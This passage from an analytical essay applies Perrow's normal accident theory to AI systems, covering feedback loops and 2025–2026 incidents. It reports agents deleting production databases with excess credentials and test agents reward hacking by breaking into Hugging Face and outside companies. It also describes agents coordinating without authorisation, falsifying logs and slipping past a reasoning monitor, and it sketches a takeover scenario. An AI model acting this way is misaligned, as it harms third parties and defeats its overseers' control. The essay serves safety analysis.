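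A bank can calculate β and γ from its own model before deployment. It can also lower the gain by penalising large model values, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. It cannot calculate ε, because that depends on how people will respond, and Perdomo and colleagues generally treat this response as unknown. The bank could estimate ε from a small trial release, though applicants may respond differently once they learn how the scoring works.

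### Predictive policing

Some police forces use software that sends patrols to the areas with the most recorded crime. Patrols record the crimes they see, which adds to the totals for those areas. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this as drawing balls from an urn. The colour of the ball determines which of two areas the officer patrols. The ball is then put back, and if the officer sees a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

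If officers encounter crime on 10 per cent of visits to one area and 11 per cent to the other, all patrols eventually go to the second area. If the two rates are equal, the split between the areas settles at a value that depends on the starting records and early luck, so the force never learns that the rates are equal.

Runaway can take an extremely long time, however. Ignoring chance, if the areas start with equal counts, the quieter area's count must grow about 3.5 billion-fold before the busier area gets 90 per cent of the patrols. Runaway is much faster when old records expire, because new ones then make up more of the total. Ensign and colleagues simulated this using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, removing about 1 per cent of the balls each round. The busier of two areas should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically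 all of them.

Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they do not depend on where the patrols go. If these reports and the crimes that patrols discover are given equal weight, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derived gives the busier area about 60 per cent of patrols, which is only slightly too many.

They also found a correction. If patrols go to an area 90 per cent of the time, the force should discard 90 per cent of the crimes that patrols discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in the other area. The remaining records then reflect the crime rates. When they tested this filter in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, its predictions stayed around the correct rates instead of varying widely from run to run.

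The force can apply this correction from the first day because it knows where it sent its patrols. But the correction assumes that patrols and residents both record crime in proportion to how much there is, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting is noisy and skewed. It also leaves out deterrence, which Perdomo and colleagues point out may reduce crime where patrols are added and so lower later predictions for the area. The same software may therefore be part of both a runaway loop and a steadying one, and knowing the strength of one does not reveal the strength of the other.

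### Models trained on model output

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and earlier models wrote a growing part of it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

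*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to model collapse, a decline in models that learn from the output of earlier ones. Each model sees only a finite sample of its predecessor's output. If a rare case is missing from the sample, the next model can't learn it. Chance errors in the sample also pass down to every later generation.

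Whether this loop runs away depends mostly on what happens to the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared ways of assembling the training data for each generation. For simple linear models, their analysis gives these results:

| Data for each new generation | Squared error after 100 generations, relative to the first |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 100 times |
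| Only model output, but more of it each time | About 5 times |
| All the original data and all model output so far | About 1.6 times |

In the last case, the output that generation i learns from makes up a shrinking share of the data, so its contribution to the squared error falls as 1/i². The total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first error, however many generations follow.

Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern. Error rose over the generations when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. The original data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the test shows what repeated training adds to the starting error, not how well the models matched human writing. Image models got slowly worse even when the data accumulated, and stopped producing details such as glasses.

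Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. When an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, one team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions unrealistically assume developers will throw away all their real data, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat.

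Work from 2026 mostly supports this more limited concern. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with synthetic data alone, and that keeping a high enough proportion of real data is critical for stability. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) finds that synthetic data may improve a model's strong skills while its weak ones get worse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) studies groups of models that learn from one another, and proves that error stays controllable if every model gets information from a reliable source, directly or through other models.

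*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) starts from "strong model collapse", in which even a small share of synthetic data can leave some error that more data will not remove. The loss of accuracy is lasting, but it does not grow without limit.

Developers can measure and limit most of this loop's effect before releasing a model. They can test each generation on human-written text kept out of training, and they control how much old data they retain. Rare cases are harder to measure, because a test of 10,000 examples has only about a 10 per cent chance of including something that occurs once in 100,000. Developers also know less and less about how much new web text is written by humans, so they may misjudge the mix of human and AI text in their training data.

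### Agents that act on their own results

An agent's earlier outputs, including its mistakes, become part of its later input. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's mistakes can make further mistakes more likely. If the chance of error were instead the same at every step, this feedback would matter little for prediction, and an agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right would have about even odds of completing 69 steps without a mistake.

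In one experiment, researchers gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked for a running total of the numbers as new words arrived. They then edited the record of earlier turns to make a chosen share of the answers wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting old turns helped models that answer directly.

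This design comes close to measuring the loop gain, because the researchers controlled how much error went in and counted how much came out.

But reasoning does not always break the loop. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems to solve, along with one or two wrong solutions to each. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 per cent, and the new answers tended to have the same structure as the wrong ones. On one set of hard competition problems, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B solved 52 per cent from scratch but only 18 per cent after seeing one wrong solution. Gemini 3 Pro solved 99 per cent either way. Warning the models that the solution was wrong did not fix this.

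GPT-OSS-20B also became less accurate as it repeatedly revised its own answers. It did better when it made several fresh attempts and took the most common answer. The two studies' results probably differ because their tasks did. A model can work out the next sum without studying its earlier answers, but Cheng and colleagues told their models to check the wrong solution first.

Feedback can also strengthen unwanted behaviour, such as reward hacking, where a model scores well on a measure of success without doing the intended task. According to *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Pan and colleagues showed in 2024 that feedback loops can cause reward hacking while a model is in use, without retraining. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that an agent's actions change its later inputs, which gives it repeated chances to exploit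 a small flaw in the task specification.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models play ten games in a row with a memory of the earlier ones. Three of five models exploited a planted flaw, and after doing so once they almost always did it again, perhaps partly because they now had a record of where the flaw was. *COBALT* (2026) found that incorrect feedback still led the latest models to hack coding tasks, and that training on such feedback only partly helped.

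The score an operator watches may hide the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving system in which the agent's wording changed to suit the model that graded it. The agent's score rose, but it was no better at finding defects.

Developers can measure this loop before deployment by planting errors in an agent's history, and can weaken it by clearing the history or starting again. They can also bring in outside information at regular intervals. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the longest interval. If each step is right with probability p, and the developer wants every step in an interval to be right with probability at least τ, the interval can be at most ln τ / ln p steps long. At 95 per cent accuracy per step, a 50 per cent target allows 13 steps, and a 90 per cent target allows two. These figures apply to one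 model on one kind of task, so the developer has to measure again when either changes.

### Agents that react to one another

Suppose two shops use agents to price the same book. One agent always charges 1 per cent less than the rival shop, and the other charges 5 per cent more. Both rules are reasonable, but every time both agents update, the price rises by a factor of 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, so it doubles about every 18 rounds.

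A loop's gain is the product of the responses along it, and each shop knows only its own agent's response, so neither could discover the problem by testing its own agent, however thoroughly. Trading programs can drive one another in the same way, as market crashes have shown.

Agents that work together can pass on errors, as Xie and colleagues found, and also bad strategies. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* studied how reward hacking spreads among coding agents. Some of the code the agents submitted contained a hack that the model omitted from its written reasoning or presented there as legitimate. A company that monitored only the reasoning would therefore underestimate how far the strategy had spread.

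If one company runs all the agents, it can connect them in a test environment, introduce a small error and see whether it grows. It can't do this on the open internet, because it doesn't know which agents its own will meet. Even a correct measurement may become wrong when another company joins or changes its agent. A price cap would still stop the book's price from rising forever, and the shop could set one without knowing the gain.

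### AI that helps build its successor

Developers increasingly use AI to build AI, so each model can affect how quickly and how well they make the next one. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 report from Google that AI generates 75 per cent of the company's new code, which engineers then approve.

The formula for a disturbance also applies to progress. Suppose an improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement g times as large, which produces another, and so on. If g is below one, the total is 1/(1 − g) times the first improvement, which is five times when g is 0.8 and 20 times when g is 0.95. If g is one or above, progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it, such as a shortage of computing power. Two forecasters who agree on nearly everything about current AI can therefore expect very different futures if their estimates of g differ slightly.

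Google's figure shows that the loop exists on a large scale, but it is not enough to determine g. It covers all the company's new code, not only the code for building AI, and writing code is only part of research. If coding took 30 per cent of a project's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the project would go only 1.4 times as fast. But a few lines of AI-written code could have a very large effect if they improved how models learn.

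Faults can also travel round this loop. A model that writes training code could introduce a mistake that makes its successor worse, and a model that writes the tests could leave out the one that would have caught it. Google's engineers provide an outside check when they approve code, but Li and colleagues warn that checking is already falling behind output. They also prove that if a system that has drifted from its goal leaves exactly the same record as one that has not, automatic monitors that read only the record cannot reliably tell the two apart, no matter how many are added.

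A developer can measure how much its newest model speeds up research by comparing how quickly its researchers work with and without it. But the decision to build a successor depends on how much the successor would speed up research. Proposed waiting periods between generations would give developers more time to measure the gain from one model before building the next.

### When the gain is unknown

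If engineers know a loop's gain and can keep it well below one, they have an ordinary control problem, however many loops the system has. They also need to know how accurate their measurement is. If they measure a gain of 0.8 and could be wrong by 0.1, the effect of a steady disturbance will settle at between 3.3 and 10 times the size of the disturbance. If they could be wrong by 0.25, the gain could be above one, so they don't know whether the system is stable.

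Developers can measure a loop's gain reasonably well when the loop runs through training data or a single agent on a familiar task. They are much less likely to manage this when it runs through the public, other companies' agents or a model that does not exist yet. Such loops fit Perrow's description of unfamiliar interactions and so support premise 2, that AI systems are interactively complex. They do not make an accident certain, because the unknown gain may be low, but a long period without trouble will not show that it is.

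## Were the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 normal accidents?

The evidence so far comes mostly from checklists, formulas and small experiments. Between December 2025 and July 2026, AI agents also deleted live systems and broke into other companies' computers. In November 2026 a string of outages with no direct AI cause hit Microsoft, the US air traffic network and others. Four questions, drawn from Perrow's definitions, help to decide which of these incidents were normal accidents:

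- Did several things fail? People, procedures and settings count as components, as they did for Perrow.
- Was the interaction unforeseen? The answer is "partly" if somebody had noticed the danger but the people in charge had not.
- Was it incomprehensible at the time? An accident that nobody was watching does not qualify. People must have tried to understand it and failed.
- Was there no time to step in?

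The first three questions concern interactive complexity and the last concerns tight coupling. Even Three Mile Island does not get a clear yes on all four, because engineers had described the sequence in memos and almost two and a half hours passed before someone closed the backup valve. An accident can therefore qualify even if one or two of the answers are "partly".

### Two deletions

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", as WIXX quotes the newspaper. Employees told the newspaper that the company gave its AI tools the same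 permissions as the person operating them. Such changes normally need a second person's approval, but this one did not.

Amazon disputes this account. It blames user error, a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It says the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon calls the claim that that outage affected AWS "entirely false". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both accounts of the December outage.

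The dispute over blame makes little difference to the classification, because both accounts include an engineer with more access than intended. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that one of the newspaper's sources called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". An agent with too much access made a drastic change that nobody else had to approve, which is a component failure accident whether the faulty component was the agent, the engineer or the permissions.

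The second deletion is harder to classify. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it found that a login did not match. Crane, the company's founder, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using another login from an unrelated file. Staff had created that login to manage web addresses and did not know that it also permitted deletions. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the hosting company, Railway, had no confirmation step.

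The ordinary backups were on the same volume, so they appeared to be gone too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy. Customers were arriving to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings, and he spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

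Crane had complained that Railway's logins could not be restricted to one purpose. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that narrower logins existed but the company had not made it obvious which one to choose. Railway had also kept off-site copies all along, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the screen, much like the misleading light at Three Mile Island. Crane knew within ten minutes what had happened, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

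Crane had not foreseen this combination, but Railway knew about several of its parts. Its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes the backups. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but no time to undo one made by a program that sent the command directly. The accident closely matches one of the unsafe "delete" commands in the earlier control-based example, where an agent deletes live records that it has treated as a test copy. An analyst could have found the danger without predicting the exact sequence.

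Crane later asked the agent to explain its actions, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent issued the command. A language model generates such an explanation from the text in its context, and it may not match the process that produced the command.

### Tests that reached real systems

AI companies test how well their models can attack computers to learn what safeguards each model needs before release. They run these tests in closed environments and switch off the usual safeguards. In 2026, two companies found that their models had entered real systems during such tests.

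Anthropic published an assessment of four of these incidents in September. Each model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access, but it did. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. One model attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to target.

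In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. By September it had changed its view. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models themselves had two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning that favoured whatever interpretation let the task continue.

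Several things had therefore failed, in a combination that was partly unforeseen, since Anthropic had never tested an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within bounds. But a test environment with an unintended internet connection is a familiar hazard. Each run also involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to intervene, but nobody did because nobody was aware of the problem. Anthropic did not find the earliest incident, from January, until August.

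It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. Most of the runs searched had no open connection to misuse, so this low rate is a poor guide to how the models behave when they have one.

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI was much larger. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models on a set of 898 hard exercises. It had meant to keep the agents apart and offline, but some began to exchange messages and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI let in three outside investigators for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. In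 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, count about 1,200 agents on an unapproved message board and roughly 700 in the attack.

The agents were trying to cheat. Many had been given exercises that could not be solved as set. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

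Several items on Perrow's checklist for complexity were present. All the agents depended on one shared service, which connected tests that the company believed were separate. Messages from one agent entered another's input, creating an unplanned feedback loop. In one case an agent paused because it lacked permission to attack an outside company, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead that it had no authority to give.

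Staff also misjudged the problem. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also noticed some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled an outage of the shared service in early July did not know how significant these observations were. They treated the outage as a security problem, had the service repaired and let the tests resume. By 8 July agents were exchanging messages again.

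The biggest difference between this incident and Perrow's cases is that staff had more time to intervene. The alert that led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests came eleven days after the restart and nearly eight weeks after the first warning signs. The company already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Some of the interactions were as unfamiliar as those in a reactor, but staff could have stopped the tests at any point, and doing so would only have delayed some results.

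### The November outages

Segal explains in *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing* that the November 2026 outages appear to have had separate causes. They are still a useful comparison because two of them fit Perrow's description well.

On 12 November much of Microsoft's email and office software stopped working around the world. Spiker (2026) relays the company's account in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*. A software change that Microsoft began to install in July contained a hidden defect. The defect did no harm for over three months, but then it combined with heavier traffic and a cut in server capacity, and more than 80 per cent of the servers in a key network gateway stopped responding. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines.

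The capacity cut was 14 per cent, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). With the same traffic, each remaining server would have about 16 per cent more work. In a cascade, every server that fails adds to the load on the others. If each failure causes more than one further failure on average, the loop gain is above one and most of the servers can go down. The outage is less surprising given that Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, describes the bug as "previously-encountered".

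The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours. Airlines cancelled 16,000 flights, according to AFP's *How a router installation in rural Arkansas*. The head of the FAA blamed a badly installed router combined with a flaw in a fibre-optic line, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Slashdot's *FAA Identifies Patches for Last Week's Flight-Grounding Router Issue* (2026) reports that investigators had to recreate the problem in a laboratory before they believed they had found the cause. The FAA had reportedly introduced an AI tool for planning air traffic a few days earlier, but the transportation secretary denied that it was connected to the core radar and tracking systems.

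AI had an indirect role in at least one outage. On 17 November an internal network at the National Security Agency went offline during maintenance. The director of national intelligence attributed the outage to urgent repairs to PHP, a programming language used by many websites, after which some systems did not restart properly. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that AI had helped to find the flaws that made the repairs urgent. When AI finds flaws faster, staff have less time to test each repair before attackers can exploit the flaw. AI can therefore tighten the coupling of systems that contain no AI.

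### Results of the test

| Case | Several failures? | Interaction unforeseen? | Incomprehensible at the time? | No time to step in? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes: four | Partly: engineers had written memos | Yes | Partly: over two hours, but the operators did not understand the accident | Perrow's model case, though disputed |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Yes: excess access, no second approval, a drastic change | No: the risk of excess access is well known | No sign of it | Unclear: an approval step would have created time | Component failure accident |
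| PocketOS | Yes: the agent's guess, a powerful login, no delay, backups on the same volume | Partly: Railway knew about several of the parts | Partly: the cause was soon clear, but not whether the data survived | Yes: nine seconds | Borderline |
| Anthropic's tests | Yes: an open connection, vague limits, biased reasoning | Partly: nobody had tested this combination | No: nobody was watching | No: 10 to 34 hours | Component failure accident |
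| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes: misdirected agents, a shared service, missing monitors, a lost warning | Mostly: one team had seen early signs | Yes, for the leaders who handled the July outage | No: 11 days | Complex but not tightly coupled |
| Microsoft | Yes: a hidden defect, more traffic, less capacity | Mostly: tests had missed it | Probably | Partly: traffic rose 15 hours earlier, but the danger was hidden | Close to a normal accident |
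| FAA | Yes: a router and a fibre-optic line | Apparently | Yes: finding the cause took laboratory work | Partly: the network failed, but aircraft could stay on the ground | Close to a normal accident |
| NSA | Unclear | No: repairs often cause faults | Unclear | Unclear | Probably a component failure accident |

None of the four cases involving AI agents clearly meets every condition for a normal accident, and the two closest matches did not involve AI. The PocketOS deletion was as fast as any normal accident, but most of its parts were familiar. The attack on Hugging Face involved very unfamiliar interactions, but it was slow enough to stop. A team of agents with production credentials could cause a failure as complex as the attack and as fast as the deletion.

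The public knows about these cases only through leaks, complaints and voluntary disclosures, so they are not a representative sample. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of those may fit Perrow's definition of a normal accident better.

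### Failures that line up by search

An AI agent with a task may keep trying different actions until one works, and some of those actions may get past a safeguard. None of Perrow's components, such as valves, did this. This behavior can count against his theory in two opposite ways.

One conclusion is that the theory is too optimistic. Perrow's accidents are rare because several failures have to coincide by chance. Suppose there are 10,000 possible ways past a system's safeguards, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being open, independently of the others. A random fault that tests one of them gets through one time in 10,000. An agent that tries them all gets past the same safeguards 63 per cent of the time, because it needs only one to be open.

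The attack on Hugging Face looks much more like the result of a search than a coincidence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, or 22 per cent. If agents had come across the message board by chance, about 22 per cent of the exercises they discussed there should have come from this group, but 93 per cent did. Agents mostly looked for another route when they could not find a legitimate one.

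The agents also shared what they found. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about in early July, but agents found new ones within days. Unlike steam in a power station, they could search for another way through after a repair.

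A simpler search contributed to the PocketOS deletion. The powerful login might have stayed harmlessly in its file for years, but the agent needed a login and went looking for one. An organisation therefore can't assume that gaps that have long been harmless will stay so once it introduces agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

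The other conclusion is that Perrow's theory is the wrong one for these incidents. He explained how small failures, each manageable alone, combine into a large one. An agent that attacks an outside company to pass a test has a fault that is serious by itself and that engineers can identify. On this view, the attack on Hugging Face was a component failure accident involving hundreds of similar components, and the remedy is to train better ones.

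OpenAI's findings give this view some support. The company identified four patterns behind the attack: cheating to raise a score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, so training may also be able to make such behaviour less common. OpenAI is now rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

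A separate incident shows that the fault can matter even when no setting is wrong. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

There is also evidence that developers can reduce the fault:

- OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in one evaluation.
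- In Anthropic's reconstruction of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.
- When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised an attack, the model that had attacked the similarly named company went ahead much less often.

But faults are easier to identify after an accident than before one. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how serious the problem was, and its later investigation found no single root cause. Its 30 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated.

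The fault may have come from an unforeseen interaction. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to cooperate on tasks where cooperation was allowed. If so, useful training had an unwanted effect elsewhere, much like the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described. A faulty agent can also defeat a safeguard without tampering with it. When Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

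Better training also has to be extremely reliable when there are many agents. If one agent in 1,000 would still start an attack after training, the chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents would do so is 70 per cent. Others may then join in. Wijk and colleagues found that, once the attack on Hugging Face had begun, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly took part. Some others refused, so joining in was not automatic.

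A misdirected goal better explains why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but Perrow's theory better explains why nothing stopped them. That required several failures at once: nobody suspected that the tests were linked, the monitors covered other work, and a warning did not reach the right people. The theory is wrong that such gaps are dangerous only when they line up by chance. As long as developers can't rule out misdirected goals, they have to assume that a capable agent may find any gap.

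### Why the losses stayed limited

Premise 4 is that accidents involving AI can be catastrophic. The incidents caused no known deaths, far below Perrow's threshold of hundreds of deaths at once. The reasons they weren't catastrophic differ, and some are more reassuring than others.

The Cost Explorer outage stayed small because the agent could affect only one service in one region. An AWS outage two months earlier was far more disruptive, lasting 15 hours and taking many customers' websites and apps offline, including ChatGPT. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. This ordinary software did more damage than the AI agent because more services depended on it.

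PocketOS got its data back because Railway had deliberately kept off-site copies in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster. The ordinary backups were on the same volume as the data, so one command removed access to both. Crane did not know that the off-site copies would let him recover the data.

Luck played a larger part in Anthropic's tests. One model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but in most re-runs it carried on.

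At Hugging Face, the agents' goal was the main limit on the harm they did. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one, and later gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. They took a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. They could have done much more harm with that access, but it would not have helped them pass the test. No engineer had designed this limit, and agents with a different goal might not have stayed within it.

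The small losses are therefore weak evidence that future losses will stay small. The same was true of the American chemical releases that could have become another Bhopal.

### What a catastrophe would need

An AI accident would probably have to meet three conditions to reach Perrow's threshold, and the incidents met none of them fully. The conditions are that the AI has authority over something people's lives depend on, such as medical treatment, a power grid or weapons, that the failure reaches many people or systems before anyone stops it, and that the harm is irreversible.

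| Incident | Authority | Scale | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer | Part of one billing service | One region | Amazon restored the service |
| PocketOS | One company's live data | One small company and its customers | Railway recovered the data |
| Anthropic's tests | Outside systems, without permission | A few organisations; 15 systems installed the package | Partial: a model deleted real records |
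| OpenAI and Hugging Face | High-level access at two companies, without permission | About 700 agents and dozens of servers | Partial: nobody can reliably recall copied data |

An agent that controls drug doses in one hospital would have authority, and its mistakes could be irreversible because they could kill or permanently injure patients. But staff might notice the mistakes after the first few cases. If thousands of hospitals installed the same faulty update overnight, the accident would also have scale. This could happen even if the agent weren't very intelligent, as long as many hospitals trusted it to act without a check.

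Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, sees a more direct route to catastrophe. Writing in a personal capacity, she feels that the attack, compared with the simple test-cheating of six months earlier, goes more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In her scenario, agents keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, and the group brings in newer models and weakens the systems that should detect it. The company hands over more and more of its work to these models, and governments and armed forces come to depend on them. She expects agents to be able to take the first step within about six months of August 2026.

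Each of Cotra's steps adds something that was missing in July. New models add scale, and delegated work adds authority. Control of the monitoring makes the damage harder to reverse, because staff can't undo damage they don't know about. The agents had already falsified some records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained a false entry about a command, though the false entries they saw were small and aimed at the automatic scorer.

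But "more than half" is an impression, because the steps can't be measured in a common unit and the later ones may be much harder. The July agents wanted to pass a test, made little effort to hide from people and stopped when their runs ended. Readers who replied to Cotra doubted that most ways of seizing power would be available within six months. One also asked why OpenAI had not tested its models on machines with no outside connection, which would have removed the first step.

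Premise 4 is therefore plausible for systems with enough authority and scale, but the incidents do not demonstrate it. People decide how much authority to give most agents, and they can withhold it where a mistake would be irreversible. In the attack on Hugging Face, however, the agents gained access that nobody had given them, so an agent may be able to do more damage than its permissions would allow.

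## Redundancy: when backups and second opinions help

Adding a spare is one of the oldest ways to make a machine safer, and AI developers apply this by having one language model check another's work. According to premise 5, no affordable design change removes the danger of catastrophe. Such a check is among the cheapest changes available, so it is a good first test of that premise.

Suppose a part fails 1 per cent of the times it is needed. If a spare fails equally often and independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. Three such parts all fail 1 time in a million, so adding spares makes the system more reliable without requiring better parts.

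### What shared causes do to a backup

The arithmetic changes when some failures have a common cause, such as a power cut that stops both parts. Let p be the chance that one part, or channel, fails, and let β be the fraction of its failures that it shares with the other channel. (This β has nothing to do with those in earlier sections.) A shared cause stops both channels with probability βp. Each also fails by itself with probability (1 − β)p, and two such failures coincide with that probability squared. The chance of losing both is therefore

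βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 0.01 and β is 0.1, this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. That is about eleven times the 0.0001 expected if the channels failed independently, even though only a tenth of each channel's failures are shared.

| Fraction of failures shared (β), with p = 0.01 | Both of two channels fail | All of three channels fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
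| 0.01 | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 925 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If redundant channels share a fraction β of their failures, total failure can be at most 1/β times rarer than the failure of one channel, however many channels engineers add. When β is 0.1, the limit is ten, and two channels already come close to it. Cutting β to 0.01 then reduces the chance of total failure more than adding any number of channels.

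Parts that wear out can have a low β because they tend to wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy which works against hardware failures does not automatically work against software design mistakes. Two copies of a program contain the same bug and fail on the same input, so β is one for that bug.

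### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming is an attempt to get around this. Separate teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

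Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But on some inputs as many as eight failed together. Suppose every program had failed on 1 per cent of inputs, which is worse than any of them did. If the failures were independent, the chance of eight programs failing together even once in a million tests would be only about 1 in 5,000. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes the study's conclusion that, for this problem, the assumption of independent errors "does not hold".

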